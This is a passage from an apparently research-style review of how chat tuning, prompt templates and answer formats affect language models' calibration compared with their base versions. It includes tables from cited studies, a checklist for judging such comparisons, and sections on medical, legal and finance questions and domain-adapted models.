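| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

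On average, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the template added 2.7. For the two Llama models, the template accounts for about half of the increase, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a LLaMA model lost most of its added errors without the template. Using the template on only one side of a comparison therefore makes tuning look worse than it is, slightly for Qwen and Gemma but much more for Llama. A comparison meant to show what users get should still keep the template, because users always have it.

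Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the 0.42 reported for the tuned Gemma 3 4B was probably computed from the chosen answer alone, as in most other studies. The model was wrong on 42% of the questions, so even if it had been certain of every answer, an ECE over all four options would be only about 0.21.

They then asked the models for their confidence directly, one option at a time, in three ways. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "true" when someone asks whether an answer is correct. The other two methods ask for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, the ECEs were:

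| Method | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made all three worse. But the base models' percentages were already badly off, with an error of 0.39, and tuning and template together added only 0.22. For stated numbers, a good part of the problem therefore seems to predate post-training, as the pretraining explanation predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a base model given no solved examples may just write a number that suits the sentence.

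### Whose answer the model is judging

Stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the tuned model's own turn of the conversation or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the models were more confident in the answer when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases (reported as "up to 26%" in the abstract).

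Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315% when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and 135% to 243% when the user supplied it. The models were overconfident in both cases, but much more so when the answers were presented as their own.

The effect was smaller on the other benchmarks, with confidence rising by 10 to 20 points on grade-school math problems and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on MMLU for the three methods. A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result.

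A base model has no conversational turns of its own, so it judges an answer as a piece of text. If a study asks the tuned model about "your answer" and the base model about "the answer", the tuned model will look more overconfident partly because of the framing. Putting the answer in the user's turn removes much of this bias. The control isn't perfect, because for percentages the two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"). The models also didn't write most of the answers presented as theirs, since the researchers inserted each of the four options.

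### Choosing an answer and choosing a format

A model can only choose between A and B if it starts its reply with a letter. A base model that sees no solved examples often starts with something else. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* separates these two kinds of uncertainty by splitting the probability of a reply y to a question x:

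$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

F is the format, here a reply that begins with an option letter. The first factor is the probability that the model picks a particular letter when it uses this format, and the second is the probability that it uses the format.

In a hypothetical question with four options, the base model gives the letters a total probability of 0.20, of which 0.12 goes to A. One round of tuning teaches it only to begin its answer with a letter, while another also changes how it divides probability among the letters.

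| | Base model | Tuned on format only | Tuned on format and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All four letters | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A's share of the letters | 60% | 60% | 95% |

Tuning on format alone raises the raw probability of A almost fivefold without changing the model's preference among the options. A study that compares raw confidence would report a large increase. A study that compares raw ECE could make the opposite mistake. If A is right on 60% of such questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.48 for the base model and 0.03 for the format-tuned model, so tuning appears to have fixed calibration that was already fine. Only the last column shows real overconfidence, which is visible in A's share of the probability on the answer letters.

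Researchers can divide each letter's probability by the letters' total, as in the last row, show the model a few solved examples, or ask for answers such as "(A)" and measure the probability after the opening bracket, when the format is already settled. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration* used the last two controls. Its base Llama models were underconfident without examples, and five examples removed most of the error. The chat-tuned models began with a letter even without examples. They were overconfident in every format, and the examples hardly changed their calibration.

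The researchers also trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on a trivial task, picking which of four options contained a given English word. Using SFT or DPO, they taught some copies only the answer format, others only the choice of letter, and others both, then tested them on MMLU. The copies that had learned only the format stayed as well calibrated as the base model is when given solved examples. Those that had learned to choose a letter became overconfident, especially the one trained by DPO on pairs with the same format but different letters. The word-matching task contains no information about how often a model is right about law or medicine, yet training on it raised the model's confidence in those subjects. This is some of the clearest evidence for the post-training explanation, though it comes from one small model.

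With the format controlled in the same way, the tuned chatbots showed different patterns. In a Llama model trained with SFT and then RLHF, confidence on MMLU rose at both steps. From Mistral-7B to the chatbot Zephyr, it stayed flat during SFT and jumped at DPO. That agrees with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, and it suggests that format alone doesn't explain the disagreement over SFT.

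A base model's calibration depends on how the question is presented. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, and better still when it included five solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 examples.

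Exam text could teach a model to assume that one of the listed answers is right, since one almost always is. This habit resembles the failure to abstain, and it was there before any tuning. A comparison that uses only the format that suits the base model will miss the habit and understate pretraining's role in overconfidence.

### Confidence in different answers

If a base model names Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.55 and its tuned version names Saskatoon with 0.99, the two numbers describe confidence in different claims. Across a benchmark, some of the difference in confidence will come from the tuned model changing its answers, for better or worse.

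*BaseCal* compares the base and tuned models' confidence in the same answer, the tuned model's reply (here, Saskatoon). Because the answers are identical, the ECEs for three tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters show how much the source of the confidence matters.

| Tuned model | TriviaQA, own confidence | TriviaQA, base model's | Natural Questions, own | Natural Questions, base model's | MMLU, own | MMLU, base model's |
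|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.257 | 0.039 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.047 |

The base model's confidence was closer to the truth in every cell, so different answers can't explain the whole gap. The base model's remaining error on Natural Questions may come as much from the measure as from pretraining. Tan and colleagues average the token probabilities of the reply. If a base model gives the first token of a wrong three-token name a probability of 0.10 and the other two tokens follow almost automatically, the average is about 0.70, so the model looks sure of a name it would seldom have produced.

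The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction. Base models may give low probabilities to a chatbot's phrasing whether or not the answer is right, and any reduction in confidence lowers the ECE of a badly overconfident model. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to improve by accident. Using the base model's probabilities lowered Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.172, but rescaling the tuned model's own probabilities by a single number, fitted on labeled answers, lowered it to 0.170. On Natural Questions, rescaling did much better than the base model (0.174 against 0.235). So *BaseCal* is good evidence that base models' probabilities are on a better scale, but weaker evidence that they contain information about uncertainty that the tuned models have lost.

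Tan and colleagues also tracked OLMo 2 through its post-training on TriviaQA. The ECE of the model's own confidence was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Most of the final error was already present after SFT, whereas in Huang and colleagues' LLaMA series, DPO added more confident errors than any other stage.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, rescale the tuned model's probabilities to match the base model's as closely as possible. They point out that doing this for all questions can mislead, because the base model's confidence describes its own answers, which may differ from the tuned model's. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of the questions, and on those the base model is right 40% of the time and the tuned model 60%. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence on that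 30% is 20 points too low for the tuned model's answers. Matching every question therefore makes the tuned model underconfident and exaggerates how overconfident it was before.

Luo and colleagues propose fitting the scale only on questions where the two models agree. For the tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, this lowered the ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% when the scale was fitted on labeled answers.

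The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no public base version. Using a Gemma base model as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. Google trained Gemma, so its base model can't show how uncertain GPT-4o's answers were before fine-tuning. The correction therefore shows that GPT-4o's probabilities were too extreme, but not which stage of training made them so.

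### Sharper probabilities or lost knowledge

A high ECE can mean that tuning destroyed a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. It can also mean that tuning stretched all the probabilities toward 0 and 1 and left that ability alone. A rescaling called temperature helps to separate the two. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

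$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are the model's ordinary ones. A higher T makes them more even without changing which option is most likely. If a model puts 0.95 on one of four options and divides the rest equally, T = 2.5 reduces the 0.95 to 0.63.

Kadavath and colleagues used RLHF to train a chat model from their base models, and its calibration looked very poor. Applying a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on three separate evaluations, so most of the problem in this case was that the model's probabilities were too extreme. They describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

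Later results suggest that a single temperature often can't correct a model's confidence across different tasks. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration* found T = 2.5 to be a strong baseline for Llama-2-Chat 70B over seven tasks, but the best temperature varied a lot between tasks. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of questions and applied it to another, ECE was about 0.09 higher on average than when the two sets matched. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. A model that answers both tax and medical questions would therefore probably need a different temperature for each.

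Tuning can also damage more than the scale of a model's confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of Llama-70B's probabilities. AUC here is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers when it skips those where its confidence is lowest. AUC falls when the model gets fewer answers right or when its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably. Adjusting a single temperature barely changes accuracy or ranking, so it can't restore a lower AUC.

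Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured both calibration and ranking in 15 chat-tuned models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. The more accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation was −0.07). Their probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones better. An earlier version of the paper, with 14 models, gives each model's AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (50% is guessing):

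| Model | Questions right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% |

Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold below which a model would abstain. That was enough to raise scores substantially when wrong answers lost one or two points. So the stronger models still have a good deal of usable information about their uncertainty after tuning. This supports the idea that post-training mostly distorts that information, though the result doesn't show how much there was before tuning.

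Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, because many wouldn't keep to the answer format. Their conclusion that fine-tuning degrades calibration relies on Kadavath and colleagues' base models, which came from a different developer and were tested on different prompts. This makes some of their results hard to interpret. For example, the tuned Llama 3.1 models were far better calibrated than the tuned Llama 3 models, at almost the same accuracy. Without results for the base models, we can't tell whether Meta's pretraining or its post-training caused the difference.

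Adjusting the temperature can't correct overconfident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models still preferred boosters (expressions of certainty) to hedges at the highest temperatures. Repairing a chatbot's expected calibration error (ECE) with temperature scaling therefore reveals little about how sure it sounds.

### Base models that are no longer pure

These comparisons assume that the base model shows what a model learns from ordinary human text, which was nearly true in 2020. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, web crawls have collected chatbot answers too. Some developers also add instruction-style question-and-answer data near the end of pretraining, as the Allen Institute for AI did with OLMo 2. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot replies may have learned some of a chatbot's certainty before anyone tunes it. If so, the gap between the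 base and tuned versions is narrower, and a comparison will make pretraining look responsible for a habit that came from the post-training of earlier models.

Leaked benchmark questions can make both models look better calibrated than they are and shrink the gap between them. Suppose a base model has 60% confidence and 50% accuracy on fresh questions, and its tuned version has 90% confidence and the same accuracy. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40. If both have memorized 30 of 100 test questions and answer those correctly with near certainty, their ECEs over the whole test fall to 0.07 and 0.28, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21.

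None of the studies above controls for either problem directly, but some of the base models are too old for chatbot text to explain their better calibration. Kadavath and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a collection from 2020, and one of them was much better calibrated than Dolly, its instruction-tuned relative. Chatbot text hasn't erased the difference in newer models either. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models, both from 2025, had ECEs of 0.04 to 0.10 on MMLU in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, although leaked MMLU questions may have lowered those figures.

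Outsiders usually can't compare the most widely used chatbots with their base models, because developers of leading closed models rarely release base versions. OpenAI's two calibration plots for GPT-4 remain an exception. Some developers don't provide the tuned model's probabilities either, so Plaut and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Nearly all the evidence on how tuning affects calibration therefore comes from open models, most of which have 70 billion parameters or fewer and few of which are reasoning models. Commercial developers may tune with more varied data or reward models for admitting doubt, but results from open models can't show whether they do.

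### A checklist

Someone who reads a new comparison of a base model with its chat-tuned version can ask:

1. **Did the tuned model also answer without its chat template?** If not, the result mixes two effects, and tuning may get the blame for both.
2. **Whose answer did the model rate?** Tuned models give higher confidence to text in their own turn.
3. **Did the researchers settle the format?** Look for solved examples or for probabilities divided by the total over the options. Without either, a base model can look underconfident when it merely doesn't start with a letter.
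4. **How often did the two versions give different answers, and which was right more often?** A score for the base model's confidence in the tuned model's answers helps here.
5. **Is there a ranking measure such as AUROC beside the ECE?** The ECE alone can't distinguish a stretched scale from lost information, and the AUROC alone can't detect overconfidence.
6. **How long were the answers, and how did the researchers combine the token probabilities?** Averages over long replies partly measure certainty about phrasing.
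7. **When did the developer collect the pretraining text, and did it include instruction data?** Contamination usually makes the effect of tuning look too small.
8. **Are there checkpoints between the first and the last?** Without them, the comparison can implicate post-training but can't single out preference fine-tuning.
9. **Does the conclusion concern the same kind of confidence as the measurement?** Letter probabilities on an exam are poor evidence about hedges in a consultation.

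Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions. A comparison that doesn't control for the template or the answer format may still get the direction of the effect right, since tuned models stayed overconfident under both controls, but its estimate of the effect's size is not very reliable.

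## Calibration on medical, bar-exam and finance questions

Chat-tuned models are much more overconfident than their base versions on medical exam questions, as they are on trivia and general knowledge. But few studies have compared them on professional questions, and most of the direct evidence comes from one medical dataset. For law, accounting and finance, the evidence is mainly averages over general benchmarks and tests of chat models without their base versions. Calibration is even harder to test on questions from real patients and clients, because many have no single right answer.

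### Medical entrance-exam questions

MedMCQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Luo and colleagues reported the expected calibration error (ECE) of three base models on it. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, reported the ECE of the chat-tuned versions.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat-tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
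| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.231 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.070 | 0.324 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 | 0.380 | 0.34 |

These increases fall within the range Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for six models on MMLU, where tuning and template together added between 0.05 and 0.36. The two columns come from different papers, so different prompts could explain a few points of the gap, but hardly 25 or 34. *SupportCal* also plots matching base and tuned models on MedMCQA and finds the base versions generally better calibrated.

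Luo and colleagues also tested three Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints from the Allen Institute for AI on MedMCQA. These are apparently the same Tülu 3 series that Huang and colleagues tested on trivia.

| Llama 3.1 8B after | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

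DPO added 0.10 to the ECE and RLVR added almost nothing. The table doesn't include a base model, but the base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.095, so SFT probably added about 0.05. Preference fine-tuning therefore raised ECE more than any other step on these medical questions, though this is only one model and one training recipe.

After rescaling with a single temperature, the three checkpoints had practically the same Brier score (last column). This suggests that the harm came from DPO stretching the scale of the model's confidence, which still separated its better medical answers from its worse ones about as well as before.

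### Indirect evidence from twelve more models

The twelve chat-tuned models in *SupportCal* had an average ECE of 0.319 on MedMCQA. The paper doesn't list ECEs for all their base versions, but its correction method gives some evidence about them. Like the earlier method of Luo and colleagues, it rescales a chat model's probabilities to match those of its base model, without using an answer key.

The earlier method left out every question on which the two versions choose different options, which for the median model is 28.9% of MedMCQA. *SupportCal* keeps these questions but gives them less weight:

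$$w = u \times c$$

Here u is the base model's probability for the chat model's option, divided by its probability for its own top choice, and c is the average of the same ratio over a few other base models. If the base model gives 0.40 to its top choice and 0.30 to the chat model's option, u is 0.75. If the other base models average 0.60, the question counts 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 times as much as one on which the base and chat models agree.

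Copying the base models' level of certainty lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the twelve chat models from 0.319 to 0.051. Because the method can only copy that certainty, the corrected chat models would have stayed overconfident about medicine if the base models had been badly overconfident about it. The method worked less well for the Yi-1.5 family, where two of three models still had an ECE above 0.10.

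Medicine doesn't seem to be a special case. *SupportCal* also tested six of the twelve chat models on math word problems. Their average ECE was 0.292 on the medical questions and 0.286 on the math problems. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence instead, the six did better on medicine (0.343) than on math (0.509). If medical text had taught models unusual certainty, the medical figures should have been clearly worse. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty.

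Part of the overconfidence also depends on the exam format. The researchers asked each question several times with the options in rotated order and averaged the probabilities, which cut the average ECE on MedMCQA from 0.319 to 0.180. Much of the models' certainty must therefore have depended on the order of the options. A patient's question has no options to reorder, so ECEs from multiple-choice exams may not apply to consultations even when the medical content is the same.

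### Law, accounting and business in general benchmarks

MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, includes professional law, accounting and medicine, with questions like those on the American bar, accountancy and medical licensing exams. Professional law makes up about 11% of its test questions and professional accounting about 2%. Comparisons of base and chat models on MMLU usually report one figure for the whole benchmark, so they provide little information about any one subject.

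A base model with a good overall ECE may still be poorly calibrated on bar-exam questions. Professional law makes up about 11% of the questions, so if the overall ECE is 0.04 and every other subject is perfectly calibrated, the ECE on professional law could be about 0.36 (0.11 × 0.36 ≈ 0.04). Accounting could be as miscalibrated as possible and add only 0.02 to the total.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably tested too few MMLU questions to split the results by subject. Fifteen of the 18 accuracy figures they report are exact multiples of 1/285, and MMLU's development set has 285 questions, five for each subject. If they used that set, each model answered only five questions on professional law. Luo and colleagues average the ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects, which gives professional law the same weight as high-school geography.

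MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, is a little more informative. More than a fifth of its questions are about law, health or business. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) used it to compare seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with their chat-tuned versions. The base models had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07, and the tuned ones 0.33 to 0.66. Accuracy rose or fell by at most three points, so the increase in ECE came mainly from the tuned models' much higher confidence.

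The tuned version of the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, got 47.8% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.48, so if it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.96. In that case, even if it had been completely certain of every answer outside law, health and business, its average confidence in those three fields would still have been about 0.8. We can't tell from the averages how often it was right in those fields. Anyone with the model weights could compute an ECE for law alone, for both the base and tuned versions, which would show whether tuning worsened calibration on law questions.

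### GPT-4 and its base model

The best-known comparison of a base model and its released version on professional questions is *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). It tested both versions of GPT-4 on practice material for the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, and on several public benchmarks. Prompts included either five solved examples or none.

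| Question set | Base, five examples | Released, five examples | Base, no examples | Released, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 1 | 86.7% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 91.5% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 84.8% |
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 3 | 85.2% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| MedQA, American questions, four options | 86.1% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 78.9% |
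| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 92.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

Nori and colleagues report that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the tuned model. On the twelve benchmark subsets outside the USMLE material, the gap averaged 3.0 points with solved examples and 3.5 without. They attribute the tuned model's lower scores to the tuning that made it safer and better at following instructions.

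OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 show a smaller effect. Across all the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. On 1,080 questions from MKSAP, a self-assessment program for doctors of internal medicine, the base model scored 77.9% and the tuned model 74.7%. The tuned model did worse on microeconomics (76.7% against 90.0%), but that exam has only 30 questions, so the difference is four answers. It did better on the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test (72.0% against 67.0%), which tests reasoning and reading more than law. The comparison doesn't include a bar exam, although OpenAI published a bar-exam score for the tuned model.

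These differences in accuracy can explain only a little of the overconfidence. If a model stays as confident as before but its accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, its overconfidence grows by 0.03, whereas ECE on MedMCQA rose by 0.14 to 0.34.

Nori and colleagues measured calibration, but only for the released GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Among GPT-4's answers to USMLE questions, those with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Overall, GPT-3.5 got 49% to 59% of the USMLE questions right, depending on the set and the prompt, so its most confident answers were hardly more accurate than its average ones.

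These curves don't include the base model, so they can't show that tuning caused overconfidence, though people sometimes cite them in arguments about tuning. Both plotted models had gone through post-training, so tuning alone can't explain why one was so much better calibrated than the other. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, and the chat models in *SupportCal* fit that suggestion, at least within a family. On MedMCQA, the ECE of the Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.324 at 7 billion parameters to 0.273 at 14 billion and 0.206 at 32 billion, and the Gemma 3 and Yi-1.5 families show the same trend. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident.

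Memorized exam questions could also have made GPT-4 look well calibrated. Nori and colleagues checked for this by giving the model part of a question and measuring how closely it reproduced the rest, a test that can detect memorization but can't rule it out. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension set, GPT-4 reproduced questions with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the USMLE material, which is behind a paywall, it never reached 50% overlap.

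### Clinical calculations

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat-tuned models on tasks closer to clinical work. It used MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 calculation tasks of 55 types, such as risk scores, lab values and drug dosages. Each model tried each problem 20 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right (Pass@20). The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no solved examples.

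| Model | Base | Chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

The base version did better in four of these six pairs. It also did better in two pairs outside these six, SmolLM 3B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, by the largest margins on MedCalc (23 and 33 points). Those two pairs are best set aside because their base versions have identical scores, to two decimals, in six of the seven question categories, which looks like a copying error.

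Pass@20 measures accuracy, but confidence affects it. Suppose two models each answer correctly in 10% of attempts. The first varies its answers, so its chance of getting a question right at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The second gives the same answer every time and is right on one question in ten, so its Pass@20 is 10%. If chat tuning concentrates a model's probability on one answer, its Pass@20 should fall even if a single attempt is as accurate as before. The results are what we would expect if the tuned models were more certain of their wrong answers.

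The study can't separate this explanation from others because Munjal and colleagues sampled the two versions differently. They forced the base models to begin each attempt with a different first token, which guarantees some variety, but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models. They acknowledge that they did not try the same method on both. Until someone does, the base models' lead on MedCalc is weak evidence about tuning and no direct evidence about calibration.

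### Chat models without a base version beside them

Most tests of confidence in medicine, law and finance use only finished chat models, often because no base version is available. These tests can show how far users should trust a product and how products compare, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

Exam questions can easily make a model look better calibrated than it is. In an early example, *Assessment of GPT-4's performance in a USMLE-based case study*, Dhakal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 84 USMLE questions and 16 from high-school biology textbooks. They asked for its confidence, from 0 to 1, before and after it saw each question. GPT-4 got 92 right in one run and 88 in another, where they told it after each answer whether the answer was correct. Its average stated confidence after seeing the question was 0.94, only a few points above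 its accuracy.

Before the model had seen the question, its average confidence was already 0.91, and the standard deviation of its ratings was only about 0.05. A model that always gives its confidence as 0.9 will look well calibrated on an exam where it scores 90% and badly overconfident on one where it scores 60%. The two runs also had only 8 and 12 wrong answers, too few to show much about whether confidence fell when the model was wrong, though it was sometimes high on those answers.

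Later studies used harder questions or weaker models and found larger errors. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) asked models to judge single medical facts, without a case to reason through. General-purpose models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B were far from calibrated, and two models with extra medical training were better calibrated. In *SupportCal*, stated confidence was worse calibrated than answer probabilities for 11 of the 12 chat models on MedMCQA, with an average ECE of 0.383. Asking for the confidence five times and combining the replies lowered the average ECE to 0.297, which is still a large error.

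In finance, *Confidently Wrong* repeatedly sampled answers from three chat models of similar size and found a nearly fourfold range in how often they gave the same wrong answer every time. How developers build these models therefore matters a lot. But each developer used its own pretraining text and its own tuning recipe, so the test can't show whether the text or the tuning produced the difference.

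The test of Indian contract law by John and colleagues is slightly more informative because it compares two kinds of question within one product. Meta AI did much worse on the amended rules than on the basic topics, but its stated confidence on them was still high. The same tuning affected both sets of answers, so it can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though it may explain why confidence didn't drop too. Without the base model, nobody can check whether confidence on the amended rules was lower before tuning.

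### Exam questions and client questions

Nearly all the results above come from multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Patients and clients leave out facts that an exam question would state, ask about several things at once, and sometimes ask questions on which good professionals disagree.

Researchers favor exams partly because they are easy to grade. Nori and colleagues left out three sets of health questions with long answers because judging them takes extensive expert analysis. They also left out the part of the USMLE in which candidates manage simulated patients. They could measure probabilities only where the model scored a fixed list of options, and they call calibration for long answers an open research area.

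Their method also made it nearly impossible for the model to decline, because it raised the scores of the option letters so strongly that GPT-4 would reply with a letter and nothing else. This is a sensible way to run an exam, but a good adviser sometimes declines to answer.

Good exam results can hide guesses made without relevant information. About 14% of the USMLE self-assessment questions referred to a photograph, chart or other medium that the text-only version of GPT-4 couldn't see. Given five solved examples, it got 70% of these questions right, compared with 90% of the questions without images. In one case it diagnosed the cause of a man's heartburn from his history alone, although the question referred to a photograph of his esophagus. Guessing the most common cause is good exam technique, but a doctor who hadn't seen the photograph would ask for it.

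Calibration can be the wrong standard for such questions. Suppose a client asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit, and the answer is yes if she signed an inventory when she moved in and no otherwise. If 70% of the clients who ask this signed one, a model that always answers yes with a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. It is still a poor adviser, because it could have settled each case by asking whether the client signed.

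Training or selecting models on an answer key that hides disagreement among experts would also reward certainty that the experts lack. For example, ten cardiologists might split six to four over whether to prescribe a drug in each of many cases, and researchers might take the majority's choice as the correct answer. A model that puts 0.6 on the majority's choice each time would match the experts' views exactly. It would look underconfident by 40 points, though, because the answer key would mark it right every time. A model that puts 0.99 on the same choices would look almost perfectly calibrated.

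Some evidence suggests that overconfidence is worse when a model has to write its own answer. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and state their confidence. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average expected calibration error was 0.243 on closed questions, which limit the possible answers, and 0.419 on open ones. Closed questions are easier to get right by luck, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even the best prompting strategy only reduced the error on open questions to 0.356.

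Fitting a correction curve to questions with known answers worked much better, reducing the ECE to about 0.04 for both kinds. A clinic or law firm would find this hard to copy because it would need a large set of its own clients' questions with agreed answers, and many of those questions have none.

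## Medical, legal and finance models trained on extra professional data

Researchers can test whether source text sets a model's confidence by studying domain-adapted models, which developers train further on one profession's papers, case law or exam questions. If source text does set confidence, this extra material should change a model's calibration before any preference training. Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version shows only what tuning adds, because both share the same pretraining text.

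How continued pretraining changes calibration should depend on the added text. The training loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model's probabilities should move toward the frequencies in the added documents. If those documents are correct and the model learns from them, confidence and accuracy should rise together and calibration should hold. If they are one-sided, as with decades of Indian judgments under a repealed rule, confidence should rise but accuracy should not. Overconfidence on every kind of question would be harder to attribute to the text.

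### What developers add

"Medical model" can mean a model given continued pretraining on raw documents such as journal articles, supervised fine-tuning on medical questions and answers, or preference fine-tuning on pairs of medical answers. Only continued pretraining directly tests whether overconfident answers come from pretraining text.

| Model | Starting point | Raw professional text | Professional questions and answers | Preferences between professional answers |
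|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT (finance) | Nothing | 363 billion tokens, with 345 billion general ones | None | None |
| FinPythia-6.9B (finance) | Pythia, a base model | 23.9 billion tokens | None | None |
| Meditron-7B (medicine) | Llama 2, a base model | Medical papers and guidelines | None | None |
| SaulLM-7B (law) | Mistral-7B, a base model | About 30 billion tokens | Only in its Instruct version | None |
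| BioMistral-7B (medicine) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model | 3 billion tokens | None | None |
| UltraMedical-8B (medicine) | Llama 3.1 8B | None | About 410,000 | About 100,000 |

The starting model can matter as much as the added data. Training a chat-tuned model on raw text may erase some of its earlier tuning, so a change in calibration could come from that loss rather than from the content of the medical papers.

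### Tuning on medical questions and answers

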